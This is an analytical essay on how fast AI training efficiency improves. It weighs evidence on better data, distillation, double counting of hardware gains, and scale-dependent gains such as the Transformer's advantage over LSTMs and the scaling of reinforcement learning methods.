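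There are signs that progress accelerated further in 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR studied Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and scores for unreleased models. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

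Converting this into efficiency requires an assumption about the earlier pace. Suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. To double the pace of capability gains, effective compute would have to grow 225-fold a year, the square of 15. If training compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. For capability gains at 1.3 times the old pace, efficiency would have to grow only about sevenfold.

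## Better data and learning from larger models

If algorithmic progress makes training ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, in February 2019. Anson Ho, whose newsletter post for Epoch AI gives tenfold as his best guess, admits that a million seems crazy, because the two designs don't differ much. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. It also has newer ways of relating words to one another and of tracking their order, but these changes don't seem large enough to explain a millionfold gain.

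The millionfold figure is so large partly because it applies today's rate to the years before post-training became important. At threefold a year, the gain over six years would be about 730-fold, which is less absurd but still large for such modest changes in design.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that counted compute doesn't explain. It therefore also includes better training data, help from stronger models, and uncounted compute, none of which would show up in a comparison of the two designs.

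### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should treat data as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's larger dataset included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to what benchmarks test.

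Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A pupil who has spent their whole upbringing preparing for an exam will beat an equally gifted pupil who has never sat one, even if neither has seen the questions. The gain is specific to the exam, though, and Millidge expects Llama 2 still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008.

He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from the big AI companies. That shows how much the companies value data, but not how much compute the data saves. His comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate data quality either. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute, so some of its lead comes from ordinary scaling. Millidge says he has no detailed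 evidence, and he suggests getting some by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute each time.

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published almost exactly that experiment. It worked like this:

1. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published training recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered web text with a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.
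2. They trained small models from scratch on combinations of the two, with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best division of compute between parameters and tokens.
3. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Prediction error would not have been a fair measure, because the models had learned from different texts.
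4. They converted scores into compute. If a model needs 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old data to reach a score that it reaches with 10¹⁸ FLOP on the new data, the new data is worth a factor of ten.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

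Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe would give 44-fold, but Patel and Han put the gain from changing both at only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. That independence in scores evidently doesn't carry over to savings in compute. For a developer who already had the 2025 data, switching to the 2025 recipe seems to have saved little compute at this scale.

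Fifteenfold is also a long way from 730-fold, let alone a million. Patel and Han give several reasons why their experiment would miss much of the progress at the frontier:

- Their largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. Much research on recipes goes into making huge runs possible at all, by keeping training stable and within the chips' memory. Small runs rarely have these problems, so they gain little from the solutions.
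- Small models have little capacity, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Large models can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering may even hurt them, because it leaves less text and they would have to reread it many times.
- The experiment covers only pre-training, although many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.
- It includes no synthetic data and no material written by experts. Most of the datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web.
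- Patel and Han could tune the recipes only to a limited extent, so the figure for recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest.

Both reasons related to scale suggest a larger role for recipes, so data's share of pre-training progress at the frontier may well be below two-thirds. Including the missing synthetic and expert data would push that share back up. Nobody has published a similar experiment large enough to settle the matter.

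Which dataset is better also depends on the test. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but did much worse in the experiment. It includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which Patel and Han suspect are of little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might have outperformed OpenWebText on a coding benchmark.

Better data can't explain every estimate of fast progress. The 2024 language study measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and the discussion below it that practice at exam questions should hardly help with that. Ho and his co-authors did find in that study that most of the gain came from learning more per token rather than from using parameters better, but he considers this weak evidence for the role of data because small changes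 to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

An exchange between Byrnes and a reader shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and methods by comparing finished models. The reader noted that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, matches two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as a sign of better methods, but better data could also explain it. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as in the Pile, the dataset used to train the other two families.

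### How distillation works

A developer can also improve a model by having it learn from a stronger one. In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student:

1. The developer trains a large model, or takes an existing one, as the teacher.
2. The teacher reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The student reads the same text and makes its own predictions. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
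4. Customers use the student, which is smaller and so cheaper to run.

Ordinary text shows a model only the word the writer chose, while a larger teacher model also shows which other words would have fitted. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words. For the word after "the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", but also some probability to "future", "story" and "world". A student model can learn all of these probabilities from one sentence.

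In a looser form of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated. This requires no access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company can do it with a competitor's model.

Sanh and colleagues built DistilBERT, an early success of distillation, with half as many layers as BERT and 40% fewer parameters. It kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests and ran 60% faster. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that training DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, and Ho cites this figure as evidence that distillation can cut training compute 30- to 40-fold.

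The 3% figure appears to come from confusing BERT with RoBERTa, a later relative that was trained much more heavily. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this only with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 chips for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours, and 720 is 3% of that. They give no figure for BERT itself, and the reduction in compute relative to BERT was probably far smaller.

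DistilBERT also benefited from BERT's own training, because Sanh and colleagues started it from a copy of every second layer of BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the average score dropped by almost five points, nearly as much as when they removed the main part of the distillation signal.

### The teacher's share of the compute

A full account of the compute behind a distilled model has three parts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write them out in a formula that simplifies to

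total compute ≈ 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and s and t denote the student and teacher. The first term is for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher.

Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters learns from it on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2 × 10²³, and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. An analyst who counts only the student's training run includes 4% of the total. If an equally good model would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train without a teacher, the analyst will record a fivefold gain in efficiency. But a developer who started with nothing and trained both models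 would have used almost five times as much compute as by training the small model directly.

Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues support this for text prediction. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the teacher's training and wanted only one student, ordinary training always produced the better model for the same total compute. Distillation was better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and then only up to a certain budget for the student, which was higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training caught up. Beyond some point, a better teacher made the student worse because it was too hard to imitate.

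Other kinds of compute also go uncounted. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, with help from the stronger GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget. Developers also train reward models, which judge answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI leaves this additional compute out of its estimates, which are used to calculate several of the rates in the previous section.

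The low figure is right for predicting how soon others can match a known ability, because a company that can query an existing teacher model cheaply does save most of the compute. But it doesn't measure how much better the field has become at creating new abilities.

### Why distillation helps latecomers more than leaders

Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and distillation lets a competitor match it with 10²⁴. Epoch AI's post explains that the competitor still couldn't use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as good as one that would normally take 10²⁶, because distillation requires a stronger model to imitate and none exists beyond the best model. In the equation for effective compute, A would be 10 for abilities that some model already has and 1 for new ones.

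In Amodei's invented example, a model that solves 60% of coding tasks costs $100 million and one that solves 80% costs $1 billion. With distillation, a latecomer might build the 60% model for $10 million. The first 80% model would still cost $1 billion, but copying it would then be cheap too. Distillation therefore lowers the cost of catching up but not of advancing the frontier, which explains how old abilities can get cheap quickly while each new best model costs more than the last.

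The division is not absolute. In some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student predicted text better than its teacher did. Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a record-setting model, from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data can also produce new abilities if something other than a stronger model checks its quality. A reader of Byrnes's post gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner.

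The same reader doubted that distillation could keep lowering costs year after year, arguing that it gives small models a one-time boost, after which they improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that if one developer distils an older teacher into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a better teacher into one with 40 billion, the two students may perform equally well. Each improvement in teachers therefore lets a smaller student reach the same level at lower cost. The reader largely accepted this. His argument also implies that if the best models stopped improving, distillation would lower the cost of a given ability only until students reached the smallest size that works.

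Developers who come second have other advantages besides distillation. In the MIRI post, Scher adds that they know from the first breakthrough that the goal is reachable, and often get hints about how to reach it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

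### How much a student can learn

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, also by Anson Ho, collects evidence on how much training compute distillation can save. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
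| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but trails it by 22 points on GPQA, a set of science questions. Ho estimates that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Estimates of catch-up progress can therefore differ greatly depending on the benchmark.

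Savings on a broad range of abilities are probably smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, since the developers made other improvements too. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires a lot of factual knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a student model could match a teacher a hundred times its size across the full range of tasks.

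### The lag of open-weight models

Many developers of open-weight models have much less compute than the leading companies, so their results are a test of how far catch-up progress can go. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two such developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Even so, the best open-weight models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

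Suppose the lag is three months. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a model three months behind has about half as much as the frontier. If it grows 50-fold, the model has a bit more than a third. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be seven to ten months behind. To be only three months behind, it would have to get four or five times as much out of its compute. Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller without closing it, which would fit a lag of about three months.

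The three months are an assumption, and the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, not in training compute. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the true lag longer than the lag measured on benchmarks.

Learning from a competitor's model does not take much data. Ho cites a case where about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the answers of its model Claude, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. But copying a model does not let a company overtake it, and Ho doubts that copied answers can replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A leading company can also restrict access to its best model.

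### Counting the same gain twice

Rates of algorithmic progress can also be too high because they include gains that belong to hardware. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, divides progress since 2018 into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture of experts | Less than 10-fold in total, apart from the Transformer design itself |
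| Longer inputs | Ways to use less memory per token | Important, size unknown |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | Faster code, numbers with fewer digits | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written data, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New kinds of training and ability | Reinforcement learning, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

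A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.24-fold that Patel and Han later measured for recipes. Byrnes had first guessed three- to fivefold, and raised his figure after readers listed techniques he had missed. One of them estimated that a single new optimizer, Muon, gave a gain of about twofold. Another reader objected to the last row of the table because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, so this gain can be expressed as a saving in compute. The same reader noted that the data for reinforcement learning would be useless without the method, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the gain.

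Double counting arises mainly in the third row. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips. The chips now spend more time waiting for one another, so the company uses only 40% of their maximum speed, down from 60%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. The company can now do twice as many operations as before. But if it records the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies that by its doubled compute, it will conclude that its effective compute has tripled.

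In Byrnes's other example, a company buys chips that can work with less precise numbers, and its engineers adapt the training software to use the lower precision, which makes training 1.3 times cheaper. The engineers may count this as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider has already counted it as an improvement in chips.

Figures collected by a reader suggest that much of this work only keeps up with growth in the size of training runs. Training used 46% of the chips' maximum speed for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, which ran on several times as many chips.

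Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. Fourfold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. That reading is a little unfair, because Amodei said the rate had risen from an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold, and a steady rise from 1.68 to 4 over seven years would give about 800-fold. The suspicion of double counting is still reasonable, since Amodei's guess may include the effect of newer chips. Estimates that count operations are much less prone to this error, because faster code and cheaper chips don't change the count.

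Byrnes checks his categories against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small chat model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, for three hours on eight modern chips. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, which means it halved about every nine months. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

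| Cause | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Only the hardware factor has an independent basis. Chip performance per dollar has grown about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 6 over seven years. Byrnes chose the other three factors to make the product of all four 600, and he presents them as a plausible story rather than a measurement.

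The breakdown still shows how far a fall in dollar cost can exceed algorithmic progress. Hardware and optimizations make each operation cheaper or faster. Only learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by 5 × 8, or 40-fold. Over seven years that is 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han found for models of similar ability. On these figures, a 600-fold saving in money includes only a 40-fold gain of the kind A measures.

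### Fast progress without distilled models

Ho and colleagues used stitched benchmarks to estimate progress at about sixfold a year without distilled models and about fivefold with them. If distillation were behind most of the measured progress, removing distilled models should have lowered the rate. The two estimates overlap heavily, and the small difference is in the opposite direction.

This test is weaker than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' main method follows models that set capability records. Student models rarely set records, so including them could hardly have changed much. Ho and colleagues also warn that they can't reliably tell which models to remove. Companies often don't disclose distillation, and many recent models have trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data, so some of the supposedly independent models may have learned from others.

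Scher objects to the exclusion in the MIRI post. He argues that existing models will, by default, help to train future ones, so an estimate of catch-up progress should include that help. He is right about catch-up progress, but the exclusion makes sense for frontier progress if analysts can carry it out.

His own example shows another cost that training compute leaves out, that of running the model. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it produced about 60 million output tokens on the same set of tests for which the older one produced 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, an 11-fold increase. Before post-training,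 the two models were very close in ability, so the newer recipe had still saved a great deal of compute in pre-training.

Ho thinks that better data and distillation explain much of the fast progress, partly because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. He isn't convinced that they explain all of it, because researchers find high rates of progress even when they try to exclude distilled models. His other possible explanation is that some improvements in methods save more compute the larger the training run.

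## Efficiency gains that grow with the scale of training

The equation for effective compute assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor, A, at every scale. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that an old and a new method do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 12 with the new one:

| Training compute | Points gained, old method | Points gained, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Efficiency gain |
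|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 50 | 60 | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 120 | 10²⁷ | 100 |

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new method's line. The new method's line is steeper, so the distance widens to the right of the point where the lines cross. The new method is worse to the left of that point.

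The gain is then a function of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the compute-equivalent gain f(C) so that the new method with C/f(C) of compute matches the old method with C. In the table, f(10²¹) is 10 and f(10²⁷) is 100. A developer who switches methods and stays at 10²⁰ FLOP gets a tenfold gain once, but if the developer's compute budget keeps growing, the gain grows too, even if nobody invents anything new.

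In the paper, a team led by Hans Gundlach, also first author on *The Price of Progress*, tries to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 language study.

### Small gains in small models

The team first ran ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time to see how much more compute a model then needs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all current language models, and lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. These were the gains:

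| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Together, these improvements yield less than the product of their individual gains. Multiplying the individual results gave an expected 3.55-fold loss of efficiency when the team undid four improvements at once, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. From the best earlier design to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the Model T. Old components work poorly with newer ones, so removing improvements one at a time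 exaggerates what each contributed.

The team couldn't test everything, so they used rough estimates from other research for the gains from mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), better data (threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Transformers against LSTMs

To explain the gap, the team looked for efficiency gains that grow with scale. They compared Transformers with the leading earlier design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, adjusting the learning rate for each design and size. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at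 each level of compute.

| Design | Exponent of the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

Better components barely changed how steeply a Transformer's loss fell as compute grew, but switching from LSTMs to Transformers made the fall much steeper. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

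Setting the two power laws equal shows that this gain is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. At 2017 budgets, the team's curves imply a gain of about 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold gain that the 2024 language study attributed to the same change.

### A better division of compute

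The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model bigger. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, which is called Chinchilla scaling after their model.

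The team treated the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as correct and calculated how much compute the older rule wastes. Their equation gives these results:

| Compute divided by the older rule | Factor by which a better division would reduce it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The older rule works well near the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so its flaw was easy to miss. A developer who never trained at a larger scale would gain almost nothing from the correction.

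The team acknowledges that it is uncertain how closely developers followed the older rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that an optimal split between parameters and tokens would have matched its performance with about a third of the compute. Had OpenAI followed the older rule exactly, it would have used about 11 times as much compute as necessary.

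### The total by 2023

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that the team uses for 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the older division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the gap.

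For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. So most of the measured progress in algorithms went to developers with large budgets.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that, and GPT-4's is 100 million times.

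There is even less evidence on LSTMs. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same rule, and the fits use only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, so the LSTM exponent is estimated from roughly one order of magnitude of compute. Even the 29-fold gain seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach that level of loss until nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total when the curves are extrapolated this far. The team varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. With the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that method also changes the losses at the scales the team measured, so the narrower range is the fairer test.

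The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The ICML conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes an earlier version's estimate of a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The current exponents would give roughly 7,000-fold at that scale.

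Differences in tuning may also account for part of the measured gain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would reduce the gain. However, the team cites an earlier study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs.

The paper includes no experiments on datasets and covers no innovations after 2023, so it leaves out both the data gains that Patel and Han measured and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

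### Which other methods depend on scale?

The clearest challenge to the paper's numbers concerns mixture-of-experts models, which the team assigned a constant twofold efficiency gain. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the advantage over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, grows as a power of compute. They predicted that one design would be over seven times as efficient as a dense model at 10²² FLOP.

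They then trained a model that used 0.85 billion parameters for each token. It did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and used less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at that scale, but one comparison can't show that the gain grows. Replacing twofold with sevenfold would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000 if nothing else changed, but the design is from 2025, so it can't account for progress before 2023. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, because under some of the conditions it analyzes, adding experts mainly changes the constant and not the exponent.

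Some gains shrink with scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared newer optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best newer ones, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Other researchers had reported twofold gains, many of which the paper attributes to poorly tuned baselines. In one widely used recipe, adjusting the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast.

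But a shrinking gain may be fixable, so a trend measured for one version of a method may not hold for the next. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) changed how Muon controls the size of a model's weights. At 1.2 billion parameters, the new version kept an advantage of 20–30%, and the advantage grew with longer training.

An earlier attempt to sort methods by how they scale, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), gave less convincing results. It distinguished compute-dependent innovations, which bring most of their benefit at large scale, from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, it estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, which it classed as compute-dependent, and about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which it classed as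 compute-independent.

They also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each, and measured these gains over a baseline:

| Method | Their class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
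| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods made training less efficient at both model sizes, though only slightly at the larger one. Their effect might keep improving with scale, but the experiment doesn't show them helping at any size. The combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, the gain from these methods also depends on compute.

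A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run, so its failure to improve training is weak evidence about whether its benefits need scale.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI by one of the study's authors, suggests that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of the historical efficiency gain. That figure depends on the published estimates rather than the experiment. The later LSTM comparison is much better evidence for the same general idea because it measures how the gain changes across scales.

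### Does reinforcement learning depend on scale?

Reinforcement learning offers more direct evidence that methods can change the shape of a curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare RL methods, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted each method's success rate with an S-curve:

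success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness. Methods differed in both steepness and ceiling. Switching from one formula for learning from rewards (DAPO) to another (CISPO) within the best recipe raised B from 1.77 to 2.01, with similar ceilings. With equal ceilings, the efficiency gain is proportional to the new method's compute raised to the power 2.01/1.77 − 1, so it grows about 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers depends much more strongly on scale.

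Raising the ceiling on the success rate has a more extreme effect. In the basic recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, no amount of compute would bring the success rate to 0.55, so the efficiency gain at that level is infinite. But the same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model in the best recipe, which also suggests that the value of an improvement depends on the rest of the recipe.

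Larger batches and longer chains of thought slowed progress early in training but led to higher success rates with enough compute, so a developer who compared methods only in short runs would have chosen the wrong ones.

The efficiency of RL also depends on the size of the underlying model. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise finds that larger models learn more efficiently from RL, although the advantage levels off as models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that RL needs some successes to reinforce, so it works badly on models too weak to produce any. The notes describe RL as probably scale-dependent but find no conclusive evidence.

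None of these experiments shows how RL methods compare at the frontier. Khatri and colleagues tested their curves by predicting results at about twice the compute used for fitting, a far shorter extrapolation than in the LSTM study. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training data and the subject tested.

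### The rate depends on the reference method

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers. Each model uses more compute than the one before, but the method never changes:

- Measured against LSTMs, efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute grows.
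- Measured against Transformers that follow the older rule for dividing compute, efficiency also grows, because the older rule wastes more at each new scale.
- Measured against well-balanced dense Transformers, efficiency is always twofold, so it doesn't grow at all.

All three measurements describe the same models. The first is close to what the fitted exponents imply, since fourfold yearly growth in compute gives 4^0.39, or about 1.7-fold. The zero in the third depends on assuming that mixture of experts gives a constant gain. If Tian and colleagues are right that the gain grows with compute, the third rate is also above zero, but the measured rate still depends on the reference.

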